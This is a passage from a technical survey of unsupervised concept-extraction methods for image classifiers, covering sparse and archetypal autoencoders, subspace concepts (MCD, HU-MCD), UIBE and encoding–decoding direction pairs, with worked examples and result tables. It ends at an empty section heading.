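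Gorton judged what a feature detects by looking at images from ten levels of activation, from weak to strong. This is a stricter check than looking only at the strongest examples, which can make a feature seem more specific than it is. Gorton believes the example results reflect a general trend but did not test this systematically. The study also did not measure whether the new features affect the class scores.

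InceptionV1 splits its later layers into branches with filters of different sizes, and in two of the five layers Gorton trained the autoencoder on a single branch to save computing time. In a later experiment on the whole of one layer, no feature had more than about 80% of its positive weight in the branch Gorton had used. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and gives examples of superposition across layers. An autoencoder trained on one branch or layer can therefore find only part of a feature that is spread across several.

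### Different concepts from the same data

Training the same autoencoder twice can produce two different sets of concepts. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured this by repeating the training four times, changing only the random seed. They paired each concept vector from one run with a vector from another, choosing the pairs that maximised the average cosine similarity. An average of 1 means the runs found the same vectors.

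The table shows results with 2,000 concepts for DINOv2, which is a transformer, not a convolutional network. The middle column is the share of the variation in the activations that the method reproduces.

| Method | Variation reproduced | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

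Fel, Lubana and colleagues suggest that a stability of about 0.5 means that roughly half of the concepts reappear in a new run and the rest are unrelated. The average alone does not establish this, since it would also be 0.5 if every vector had turned by 60 degrees. In both cases, an analyst cannot rely on finding the same explanation again. For the class "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had no close match in another run, with a highest cosine similarity of 0.58.

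Their remedy is to build each concept vector from real activations. In an archetypal autoencoder, every vector must be a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. From the wheel patch (4, 2, 0) and the grass patch (0, 1, 3), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the vector (3, 1.75, 0.75). A vector such as (0, 5, 0) is impossible, because no average of these patches produces it. With $C$ for the matrix of real activations and $W$ now for the weights, the concept vectors are the rows of

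$$V^\top = WC + \Lambda.$$

The strict version sets $\Lambda$ to zero. The relaxed version lets $\Lambda$ move the vectors slightly away from the averages, within a fixed limit $\delta$, which brings the reconstruction close to that of an ordinary autoencoder.

With millions of activations, $W$ would be too large to train, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues first use k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres, which serve as $C$. The optimisation then builds the concepts from these centres, so clustering no longer determines the concepts directly.

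Some of the relaxed version's gain in stability may come from greater similarity among its concept vectors, since two runs that each contain many similar vectors are easier to match. On a measure of similarity among a method's concept vectors, where lower is better, the relaxed version scored 0.973 and TopK scored 0.728.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues also ran two tests on convolutional networks. In the first, they found the concept vector closest in direction to each class's weights in the last layer, then averaged the agreement over all classes. With 32,000 concepts, the relaxed version reached 0.62 on a ResNet and 0.56 on ConvNeXt, compared with 0.31 and 0.17 for TopK, so its vectors lie closer to directions the classifier uses. But a vector that matches a class's weights may just represent the whole class, which would be less useful to a reader than vectors for its parts and textures.

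The second test used collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. Each method had to find as many concepts as there were objects, and the score measured how accurately the best single concept showed whether an object was present. On the ResNet, the strict version scored 0.963, the relaxed version 0.960, semi-NMF 0.833, TopK 0.815 and k-means 0.762.

The lower scores are less impressive than they look, because if every object is equally common, always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. Compared with that baseline, the archetypal versions come much closer than the others to finding the real objects.

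Stable vectors can still mix concepts, however. If the data contain only patches that mix wheels and grass, such as (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6), every average of those patches is also a mixture. The strict version could therefore find the same vectors in every run and never separate the wheel from the grass.

### When the true concepts can be recovered

Like Leemann and colleagues, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) ask when the activations determine the concepts that generated them. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, they use their framework to derive a known guarantee for dictionary learning.

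Suppose that each activation is an exact weighted sum of at most $L$ concept vectors. The spark of the dictionary, the set of all concept vectors, is the smallest number of its vectors that can be combined with nonzero weights to give zero. If the spark is greater than $2L$, the data determine the concept vectors up to their order and scale.

The condition first ensures that no activation has two descriptions. If two different sets of at most $L$ concepts gave the same activation, subtracting one description from the other would give a combination of at most $2L$ vectors that equals zero, which the condition rules out. The rest of the proof compares the subspaces spanned by different sets of $L$ vectors to show that any other valid dictionary must contain the same directions.

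Related concepts can easily violate the condition. If the vector for "wheel" were exactly the sum of those for "tyre" and "rim", the three vectors would be linearly dependent and the spark would be at most 3. The guarantee would then hold only if each activation contained a single concept.

The theorem also requires that every combination of up to $L$ concepts be possible, with coefficients that vary freely, so it does not apply if wheels always appear on grass. It assumes that the full distribution of activations is available, whereas a real method has a finite sample and may stop at a local minimum.

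Squires and Ravikumar point out that ordinary sparse autoencoders lack this guarantee because they limit the number of active concepts but do not enforce a minimum spark. One can still check a dictionary's spark after training. The DINOv2 autoencoders had 2,000 concepts and 90% of the coefficients at zero, so about 200 concepts were active at a time. The guarantee would require every set of 400 concept vectors to be linearly independent.

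## Concepts as subspaces: MCD and HU-MCD

The methods above represent a concept by a single direction. But a wheel seen from the side and a wheel seen at an angle may activate different filters, and one vector cannot point in both directions. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) let a concept be a subspace with as many dimensions as it needs. Like ACE, MCD clusters activations, but it looks for clusters that each lie near a subspace. It does not fit the concepts to the network's predictions, yet their contributions and one leftover term add up exactly to the class score.

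A concept with $d_l$ dimensions is the set of all weighted combinations of $d_l$ basis vectors:

$$C_l = \operatorname{span}(c_{l,1}, \dots, c_{l,d_l}).$$

A one-dimensional subspace is a line, which corresponds to an ordinary concept vector, and a two-dimensional subspace is a plane through the origin. Vielhaben and colleagues work mostly at a network's last convolutional layer, which is followed only by averaging and one linear layer. They argue that these remaining steps can only separate linear structures, so a concept at that layer never needs to be more general than a subspace. In earlier layers, curved surfaces might describe the concepts better.

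The definition removes part of the remixing problem that affects completeness. Any two vectors that span a given plane describe the same concept, so it does not matter which two the method returns. How the activation space is divided between concepts still matters, and in MCD the clustering determines this.

### Sparse subspace clustering

MCD passes whole images through the encoder and collects the activation vectors at the grid positions. The images can come from one class or from all classes.

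K-means is poorly suited to finding subspaces because it groups points around centres. Suppose a layer has two filters, and four patches have the activations (1, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 10), representing a faint wheel, a strong wheel, faint grass and strong grass. The wheels lie on one line through the origin and the grass on another. Grouping the patches by line gives a total squared distance of 81 to the cluster centres. Leaving the strong wheel alone and grouping the other three gives 61.3. K-means minimises this total, so the second grouping scores better even though it mixes a wheel with grass.

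Sparse subspace clustering, which Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) describe in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, instead asks which points can be built from which others. It writes each activation as a weighted sum of the rest,

$$a_i = \sum_{j \neq i} R_{ij}\, a_j,$$

and looks for a solution with few non-zero coefficients. The strong wheel is 10 times the faint wheel, so it needs one coefficient and no grass. A point in a plane generally needs two others from the same plane, and building it from points outside the plane usually takes more. The few points that a sparse solution selects therefore tend to share a subspace with $a_i$, even if they are far away.

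Finding the solution with the fewest nonzero coefficients is computationally hard, so Elhamifar and Vidal minimise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead. They show that this selects the right points under certain conditions on the subspaces and the data. MCD uses a later variant that tolerates noise and handles larger samples. It also discards outliers, which are points that need unusually large coefficients.

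MCD then uses the coefficients to define the similarity between points $i$ and $j$ as $|R_{ij}| + |R_{ji}|$, and groups similar points with spectral clustering. Finally, it runs PCA within each cluster. It estimates the cluster's dimension with a rule of thumb and uses that many principal components as the concept's basis.

The table of coefficients grows with the square of the number of activations, so 10,000 activations give a table of 100 million entries. Kumar and Ahuja sampled at most 10,000 activations per class because MCD was too slow with more.

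### Splitting the class score exactly

As in ICE, the class score is $y = w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is now the image's average activation and $b$ is a constant. To split this score, MCD first adds a residual subspace $C_\perp$, which contains every direction perpendicular to all of the concepts. The concepts and the residual together span the whole activation space, so the activation has an exact decomposition

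$$a = a_1 + \dots + a_m + a_\perp,$$

in which $a_l$ lies in concept $l$ and $a_\perp$ in the residual. Taking the dot product of both sides with $w$ and adding $b$ gives

$$y = b + \sum_{l=1}^{m} w \cdot a_l + w \cdot a_\perp.$$

Each term $w \cdot a_l$ is the contribution of one concept, and $w \cdot a_\perp$ is the contribution of everything the concepts leave out.

Here is the calculation in three dimensions. Let the only concept, "wheel", be the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The residual is then the line through (0, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to both. Take an image with activation $a = (2, 3, 1)$, and let the class have weights $w = (2, 1, 3)$ and $b = 1$. The activation splits into

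$$(2, 3, 1) = \underbrace{2\,(1, 0, 0) + 2\,(0, 1, 1)}_{(2,\,2,\,2)} + \underbrace{1\,(0, 1, -1)}_{(0,\,1,\,-1)}.$$

The wheel contributes $w \cdot (2, 2, 2) = 4 + 2 + 6 = 12$, and the residual contributes $w \cdot (0, 1, -1) = 1 - 3 = -2$. With the constant, the score is 1 + 12 − 2 = 11. Applying the head directly to the activation also gives 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11.

The same split works at every grid position before averaging, which gives a coarse map of where each concept raises or lowers the class score. MCD draws a second map from the length of $a_l$ at each position. This map shows where the concept is present, whether or not it affects the class score.

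### What exactness does not guarantee

The sum is exact because of how the residual is defined. It would also be exact for randomly chosen subspaces, so it is not evidence that the concepts are the right ones. The same is possible with single-vector methods. If ICE listed the contribution of its reconstruction error as an extra term, its contributions would also add up to the network's score. MCD does add a way to cover more of the activation space with fewer concepts.

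The split is also unique only if the basis vectors of all the concept subspaces together are linearly independent. Vielhaben and colleagues state a weaker condition, that no two subspaces overlap except at zero. Three different lines through the origin in a plane satisfy this, but a vector in that plane can be split among them in infinitely many ways. The stronger condition probably held in their experiments, where a few hundred basis vectors shared a space of 2,048 dimensions.

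Even a unique split can be hard to interpret when concepts are not perpendicular. For example, the activation (1, 3) and the weights (1, 1) give a score of 4 without the constant. If the only concept is the direction (1, 0), it contributes 1 and the residual contributes 3. With a second concept in the direction (0.8, 0.6), the activation is −3 times the first direction plus 5 times the second, so the contributions are −3 and 7. They still add up to 4, but the first concept now lowers the class score instead of raising it, although neither the image nor the network has changed.

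Vielhaben and colleagues tested a version with perpendicular concepts, which avoids this problem, but found it less useful. In a picture of a golden retriever, only the ordinary version separated the dog's head from its fur. They suggest that related parts of an animal have similar activations, which perpendicular subspaces cannot represent.

### Completeness from the weights

MCD measures completeness on the weights that produce the class score, not on accuracy as Yeh and colleagues do. It splits $w$ in the same way as an activation and calculates how much of it lies outside the residual:

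$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w_\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

In the example, $w_\perp = (0, -1, 1)$, so completeness is 1 − 2/14 = 0.86. This measure needs no trained map, so it avoids the shortcuts that the map of Yeh and colleagues can learn.

However, the measure depends only on the class, not on the particular image. For an image with activation (0, 4, 0), the wheel would contribute 8 and the residual −4. The residual would cancel half of the wheel's contribution, even though completeness is still 0.86.

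Vielhaben and colleagues chose the number of concepts by adding them until completeness reached 0.5, using ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet50 trained with an improved procedure. The table shows averages over the classes. The angles are converted from the paper's measure of distance between subspaces, and 90° means perpendicular.

| Method | Dimensions per concept | Concepts needed | Typical angle between concepts |
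|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 44.2 | 4.8 | 68° |
| MCD with k-means | 74.7 | 2.7 | 48° |
| MCD, perpendicular concepts | 44.2 | 4.8 | 90° |
| PCA | 1 | 146.7 | 90° |

PCA needed about 30 times as many concepts as MCD, so Vielhaben and colleagues consider it less concise. But MCD's concepts have roughly 4.8 × 44.2 ≈ 212 dimensions in total, more than PCA's 147. MCD therefore groups the information into fewer concepts without reducing the amount of information. The paper labels the PCA version "ICE", although Zhang and colleagues preferred NMF, so the comparison does not cover ICE in its usual form.

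A random subspace with 212 of the 2,048 dimensions would have an expected completeness of about 0.10. MCD's completeness is 0.5, and this difference is better evidence for its concepts than the exact sum.

For a picture of a police van, MCD returned five concepts that Vielhaben and colleagues tentatively describe as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. The first two contributed most to the score. The residual mainly covered the background and was the only part that contributed negatively.

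They also ran a deletion test, filling each removed region with plausible surroundings instead of grey. Accuracy fell faster with MCD than with ACE or the k-means version. With PCA and perpendicular concepts, accuracy stopped falling after the first deletion because one concept covered nearly everything relevant. They warn that a steep fall is not always good, since a single concept covering the whole object would produce the steepest fall but explain nothing. As in the ConEx tests, ACE was at a disadvantage because it had only one ranking per class.

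### HU-MCD: segments that people recognise

Vielhaben and colleagues did not test whether people understand MCD's concepts, and they accept that the concepts may confuse non-experts. They left out any term that rewards readability because such a term could make a network look more interpretable than it is. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, takes the opposite view. Their method, HU-MCD, keeps MCD's subspaces and exact split but clusters image segments, as ACE does.

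The segments come from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network for outlining objects. *Segment Anything* (2023) describes an encoder for the image, a second encoder for a prompt such as a point or a box, and a decoder that combines their outputs into an outline. HU-MCD runs SAM on 400 images per class, uses its finest segmentation, and ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the image. SAM learned from outlines that people had checked or drawn, so its segments are more likely than SLIC's to match a whole object or a nameable part. The average number of segments per image determines the number of clusters, which ranged from 11 for airliners to 20 for police vans.

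HU-MCD still has to pass an irregularly shaped segment through a network built for rectangular images. It adapts layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) introduced in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They explain that filling the removed areas with a plain colour is misleading, because a ResNet may classify a photograph with many small squares blacked out as a maze or a crossword.

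Layer masking carries a map of the visible region through the network alongside the activations. At each convolution it does the following:

1. It sets everything outside the visible region to zero.
2. It fills a thin border around the region with averages of neighbouring visible values, as ConEx does in its first layer.
3. It applies the filter and updates the map, marking an output position as visible if at least one of its inputs was.

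The final averaging step counts only visible positions. If a segment occupies 7 of the 49 positions, the network divides the total by 7, so a small segment does not get a weak activation just because of its size. With half of an image's patches removed in this way, a ResNet-50 kept over 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

Grobrügge and colleagues changed the first layer because SAM's outlines follow objects closely, and the border from step 2 would blur the outline of a tyre into a uniform patch. HU-MCD includes the real pixels just outside the segment in the first convolution and starts masking afterwards. For segments that cover more than a quarter of the image, it shrinks the visible region slightly, because a large piece of background could otherwise reveal the shape of the object cut out of it.

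HU-MCD ranks concepts by contributions computed from segments that pass through the network one at a time. The contributions for a segment add up exactly to the score of that isolated segment, but their sum over all segments may not equal the score of the whole photograph, because the network processes each segment without its context.

### What people made of the concepts

Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD, ACE and MCD on 41 people recruited online. Participants did a matching task similar to the one in the ConEx study, choosing between zero and three of five candidate concepts from one class. Each person answered five questions per method, said which concepts they recognised, and described those in one or two words.

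| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts recognised | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Concepts recognised and given a unique description | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts but could match only 31%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Grobrügge and colleagues say this is because MCD's concepts for a class look very similar to one another. People's descriptions of the concepts support this explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical, two people's descriptions of the same MCD concept had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.38 for descriptions of different concepts. For HU-MCD, the figures were 0.49 and 0.28.

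The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MCD, because the task required at least five concepts per class. MCD averages 4.8 at a completeness of 0.5, so it probably had to split its concepts further for some classes. The study also excluded participants who scored below 20%, which raises the averages.

SAM's sharp outlines are a likely cause of HU-MCD's advantage over MCD. The subspaces cannot be the cause, since both methods use them. MCD highlights blurry blocks enlarged from the activation grid, while HU-MCD highlights a complete wheel or wing. The study did not test a version of HU-MCD with one direction per concept, which would have shown whether the extra dimensions help or hinder people.

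Grobrügge and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests on 500 validation images from the same ten classes. Accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with ACE or MCD as they removed concepts. In the insertion test, ACE did little better than a random order, and HU-MCD did at least as well as MCD. The paper presents these results as curves without summary numbers, and it does not test ICE or CRAFT.

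Kumar and Ahuja compared all of these methods except ACE, using a simple surrogate instead of deletion. They gave each method five concepts per class and measured how much the class probabilities computed from the concepts differed from the network's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a ResNet-50, the error was 0.384 for HU-MCD, 0.426 for MCD, 0.628 for ICE and 0.878 for CRAFT. With more concepts, MCD had a lower error than HU-MCD.

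Comparing methods by their number of concepts favours the subspace methods here. Five ICE concepts give the surrogate five coefficients per class, while five subspaces with dozens of dimensions each give it far more, because every dimension has its own importance. A person doing the same arithmetic would have to track far more than five items.

### The unnamed part of the prediction

Kumar and Ahuja set the residual to zero in this comparison because a reader cannot interpret it. The concepts alone then no longer add up to the class score. Users face the same choice: they can keep the residual and get an exact sum with an unexplained term, or drop it and get an approximate explanation.

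The unexplained term is often large, even when completeness seems high. Grobrügge and colleagues report completeness between 0.65 for airliners and 0.79 for police vans. Completeness uses squared lengths, so for airliners the residual part of the weight vector is $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$ times as long as the whole vector. At MCD's setting, a completeness of 0.5, the residual is 0.71 times as long. The deletion tests do not show how much this matters, because both papers leave the residual's regions out of the deletions.

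The size of the residual also depends on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", Vielhaben and colleagues found that five concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 on an ordinary ResNet50 but only 0.49 on the version with improved training. Across the ten classes, completeness was lower with 30 concepts on the newer version than with three on the older one. ACE would not reveal this difference, since it does not measure what its clusters miss.

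Even the named part is harder to illustrate than a single direction. With one concept vector, examples can be ordered from weak to strong, and a given coefficient always contributes the same amount to a class. Activations in a plane have no such order, and two of the same length can contribute different amounts. In the three-dimensional example, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1.41, 1.41) both lie in the wheel plane and have a length of 2, but they contribute 4 and about 5.7. MCD illustrates a concept with the images that have the longest component in its subspace, so the examples may all come from one part of the plane.

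HU-MCD makes the examples easier to recognise, but it can only find concepts that fit SAM's outlines. It found human hands as a concept for "tailed frog", a correlation in the photographs that has nothing to do with frogs. *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders, argues that HU-MCD finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft. This is plausible, because a colour or texture often has no outline separate from its object, but the paper doesn't measure it. *ConceptScope* also states that HU-MCD has no formal way to relate concepts to a class, which seems mistaken, since HU-MCD's split of the class score does this.

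## Learning directions from sparsity and influence on the output

In a layer with 512 filters, any set of 512 perpendicular directions can reconstruct every activation exactly. These sets are rotations of one another, and neither reconstruction error nor completeness can favour one over another. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) choose the rotation on the basis that a small patch of an image should show only a few recognisable concepts.

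### Few concepts per patch

A patch of a red car is an example of "car" and "red", but not of "plane", "sky" or "white". If each direction detected one such concept, most detectors would be off at any given grid position. Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction (UIBE) looks for directions that behave this way. It turns each direction $w_i$ into a detector with a threshold $b_i$, whose output for the activation $a_t$ at position $t$ is

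$$y_{t,i} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i \cdot a_t - b_i}{M}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the margin $M$ sets how gradually the output rises. The directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Training adjusts the directions, the threshold and the margin by gradient descent, using images from all classes and no concept labels.

Let $q_{t,i}$ be the output of detector $i$ divided by the sum of all outputs at that position. UIBE combines four losses:

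$$\begin{aligned} L_{\text{sparse}} &= -\sum_i q_{t,i} \log_2 q_{t,i}, & L_{\text{active}} &= -\sum_i q_{t,i} \log_2 y_{t,i}, \\ L_{\text{idle}} &= \tfrac{1}{\nu} \max\big(0,\; \nu - \overline{y_i^{\gamma}}\big), & L_{\text{margin}} &= \tfrac{1}{M}. \end{aligned}$$

The first loss is the entropy of the outputs. It is 1 for outputs of (0.9, 0.9, 0) and 0 for (0.9, 0, 0). It is also 0 for (0.2, 0, 0), because $q$ keeps only the proportions, even though a detector with an output of 0.2 has not found anything. The second loss separates the last two cases, since it is 0.15 for an output of 0.9 and 2.32 for an output of 0.2.

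The third loss penalises detectors that almost never switch on. The bar denotes an average over all positions, and the power $\gamma = 2.5$ makes intermediate outputs count for less. In a typical setting with 512 detectors, each must be on at about 0.14% of positions. The fourth loss favours a wide gap between "on" and "off". UIBE averages the first two losses over positions and the third over detectors, then adds all four with weights 2, 5, 5 and 0.5.

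The requirement that directions be perpendicular needs more justification. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that independent concepts, such as "car" and "red", should have perpendicular directions, because otherwise a strong "car" activation would also count as "red". They accept that this does not suit concepts that occur together, such as "car" and "car door". They also trained directions on labelled concepts and found average angles of 85.7° and 88.2° in two networks, though the smallest angle was only 45.5°. These averages are weak evidence, because most pairs of random directions in 512 dimensions are also within about 5° of perpendicular.

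### Scoring the directions against labels

UIBE learns without labels, but Doumanoglou and colleagues evaluate it with the labelled BRODEN images. They give each detector the label that best matches the pixels it marks, then measure the match on new images using intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detector and the label share divided by the total area they cover.

Two scores, each defined as the area under a curve, reduce to simple sums. The total overlap, $S^1$, is the sum of all detectors' IoUs. The distinct overlap, $S^2$, includes only the best detector for each label. For example, two "car" detectors with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2 and a "sky" detector with 0.4 have a total overlap of 0.9 and a distinct overlap of 0.7. UIBE's total overlap was well below that of the network's own neurons without the loss for idle detectors, but well above it when that loss was included.

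UIBE also had a higher total overlap than a supervised method that trains one direction for each of 660 labelled objects and parts. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that one direction per concept may be too few, since UIBE can learn several for the same concept. But the supervised method also had to cover every labelled concept, including those that are hard to detect, whereas each UIBE direction is given whichever label fits it best. In one network, even the original neurons had a higher total overlap than the supervised directions. The supervised directions did better on distinct overlap, which matters more for finding a varied list of concepts.

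### Adding the network's prediction

UIBE's losses involve only the encoder, so a direction can satisfy them without affecting any class score. *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) adds a fifth loss that uses the head. This loss removes the detected concepts from an image's activations and rewards directions for which the network can then no longer classify the image.

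Let $\delta_{t,i} = w_i \cdot a_t - b_i$ be the amount by which a patch exceeds the threshold of detector $i$. The altered activation is

$$a'_t = a_t - \sum_i \sigma(5\,\delta_{t,i})\,\delta_{t,i}\,w_i.$$

The factor $\sigma(5\,\delta_{t,i})$ is close to 1 for a concept that is clearly present and close to 0 for one that is clearly absent. Suppose the directions for "wheel" and "grass" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both thresholds are 2, and a patch has the activation (4, 1). The wheel value exceeds its threshold by 2, so the method lowers it to about 2. The grass value is below its threshold and barely changes, so the result is about (2, 1). After altering every position, the method passes the altered grid through the head and maximises the entropy of the class probabilities.

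The new loss complements completeness by measuring whether the network can still make a prediction without the concepts. One weakness is that the head may become uncertain simply because the altered activations are unlike any real ones.

The table compares the original neurons, UIBE and the extended method on three networks. ResNet18 classifies scenes, VGG16 classifies ImageNet photographs, and ResNet50 classifies actions.

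| Network | Score | Neurons | UIBE | With the fifth loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Total overlap | 35.52 | 60.93 | 69.43 |
| ResNet18 | Distinct overlap | 18.26 | 28.39 | 31.53 |
| VGG16 | Total overlap | 34.72 | 47.58 | 48.96 |
| VGG16 | Distinct overlap | 11.86 | 11.69 | 12.11 |
| ResNet50 | Total overlap | 90.82 | 124.73 | 131.73 |
| ResNet50 | Distinct overlap | 16.24 | 18.47 | 26.94 |

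The fifth loss improved every score, though by less than 4% on VGG16. The largest gain was 45.8%, in distinct overlap on ResNet50. This is also the most convincing result, because Doumanoglou and colleagues used concept labels to tune the loss weights for the other two networks, then reused ResNet18's loss weights for ResNet50. The scores are still low in absolute terms, and even the best total for ResNet18 means an average IoU of only about 0.14 for its 512 detectors.

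The loss also changed which concepts the method found. On ResNet50, the number of detectors that matched an action rose from 140 to 1,082, and the number of different actions from 73 to 120. On ResNet18, the number of detectors that matched a scene rose from 117 to 258, close to the 261 among the original neurons. Doumanoglou and colleagues consider this plausible for networks trained to recognise actions and scenes. But a direction for "kitchen" in a scene classifier may just represent the class itself.

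### Reading a concept and writing it

UIBE uses each direction both to detect a concept and to remove it. These tasks can require different directions when something unrelated to the concept also affects the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* and the 2025 successor to UIBE both call such an influence a distractor.

Suppose a layer has two filters. A wheel adds a multiple of $v = (1, 0)$ to the activation, and sunlight adds a multiple of $n = (1, 1)$. With an amount $\alpha$ of wheel and $\beta$ of sunlight, the activation is

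$$a = \alpha v + \beta n.$$

Four patches cover the combinations of each being absent or present with strength 2:

| Wheel, $\alpha$ | Sunlight, $\beta$ | Activation $a$ | $v \cdot a$ | $w \cdot a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The dot product with $v$ is 2 both for a wheel in the shade and for sunlight without a wheel, so $v$ is a poor wheel detector. The direction $w = (1, -1)$ is perpendicular to the sunlight direction, and the dot product with $w$ equals the amount of wheel. The decoding direction $w$ is at 45° to the encoding direction $v$.

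Using $w$ to change the activation causes the opposite problem. Adding $w$ to (4, 2) gives (5, 1), which means a wheel of strength 4 and sunlight of strength 1, so the step also makes the patch darker. A class score equal to the second number would depend only on sunlight. A step along $v$ would leave this score unchanged, but a step along $w$ would lower it on every image. The TCAV score would then be 0, which would wrongly imply that wheels count against the class.

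A linear classifier trained on these four patches finds $w$, because the widest gap between patches with and without a wheel runs parallel to the sunlight direction. One can recover $v$ from the data with

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,\, w \cdot a)}{\operatorname{var}(w \cdot a)},$$

which gives (1, 0) here. With yes-or-no labels, this amounts to subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. The averages are (3, 1) with a wheel and (1, 1) without, so the difference is (2, 0), which points along $v$. FastCAV takes the same kind of difference to save computing time.

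The difference is reliable only if the distractor is independent of the concept. If every picture of a wheel were sunny and every other picture dark, the only activations would be (4, 2) and (0, 0), and their difference, (4, 2), would mix wheel and sunlight.

### How far classifier-based vectors go wrong

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compare concept vectors from linear classifiers with vectors from differences between averages, which they call pattern-based. They also calculate how much a distractor turns the classifier's weights. In their two-dimensional model, the concept lies along (1, 0) and the distractor at an angle $\theta$ from the second axis. The weights that keep the classifier's output least noisy are proportional to

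$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\theta\cos\theta}{s^2 + \cos^2\theta}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the remaining noise, and the distractor has a variance of 1. For $\theta = 45°$ and $s^2 = 0.5$, this gives (1, −0.5), about 27° away from the concept. With almost no other noise, the error approaches the 45° of the wheel example.

For tests on real networks, they found a concept's true direction by making pairs of images that differ only in that concept, such as a photograph of a skin lesion with and without a printed timestamp, and taking the difference between the two activations. Two other sets of pairs used brightened hand X-rays and drawings of birds with interchangeable parts. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true directions than the classifier's vectors on all three datasets. The classifier's vectors were better at separating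 images with the concept from those without, as expected of a decoding direction.

The bird drawings were also used to test TCAV. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and the other parts varied at random, so the network had to rely on the defining part. A TCAV score of 0.5 would wrongly indicate that this part had no influence, so scores were judged by their distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. The pattern-based vectors reached this maximum on VGG16, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet18, while the classifiers' vectors reached it only on ResNet18.

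Pahde and colleagues then used the vectors to stop networks relying on shortcuts. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a training set, so that the network learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. To correct this, they continued training with a penalty on the squared derivative of the output along the concept vector. The table shows VGG16's accuracy on test images that all contained the artefact. A support vector machine is the usual linear classifier for concept vectors.

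| Artefact | Uncorrected | Support vector machine | Pattern-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Added brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Real sticking plasters | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

For the timestamps, the pattern-based correction lowered accuracy on clean images only from 0.82 to 0.80. Its advantage was much smaller on other networks. On ResNet50, for example, it gave an accuracy of 0.71 on timestamped images, compared with 0.69 for the best classifier's vector. For the plasters, which were in the original photographs, all the corrections gave similar accuracy. The choice of vector therefore matters most when the network depends heavily on the artefact and the classifier's vector is far from the true direction.

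### Learning both directions without labels

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) extends UIBE to find both directions for each concept. The extended method no longer requires perpendicular detectors, and it assumes that an activation is a sum of several concepts, several distractors and a constant.

The method keeps UIBE's basic idea for the detectors. It gives more weight to patches on which many detectors are on, and adds a penalty for detectors that are on too often. It then computes each encoding direction $v_i$ with the covariance formula, using only patches on which detector $i$ is on, because concepts can exclude one another. Over all patches, "car" tends to be strong where "tree" is weak, so the covariance for "car" would include some "not tree". Using only patches that show cars removes this source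 of correlation.

For the formula to work, a detector must respond only to its own concept. The training therefore also pushes $w_i \cdot v_j$ towards zero for every pair of different concepts. It never estimates the distractors, so it cannot remove them directly and relies on the head to favour useful directions.

The head affects training through a new version of the uncertainty loss. The 2024 method removed only the concepts that were present, whereas the new one moves each patch to a point where every detector's output equals its threshold. The network's prediction at that point should again be as uncertain as possible. In the wheel example, a detector $w = (1, -1)$ with a threshold of 1 gives the patch (4, 2) an output of 2. The unconstrained version moves the patch to the nearest point with an output of 1, which is (3.5, 2.5), but this raises the sunlight from 2 to 2.5. The constrained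 version moves the patch only along the encoding direction, to (3, 2), which leaves the sunlight unchanged.

Several of these losses conflict. For example, a wide margin makes confident outputs harder to achieve. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore add only the sparsity and uncertainty losses together, and set a maximum acceptable value for each of the others. The user still has to choose these limits, but they are easier to interpret than weights.

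### Recovering known directions

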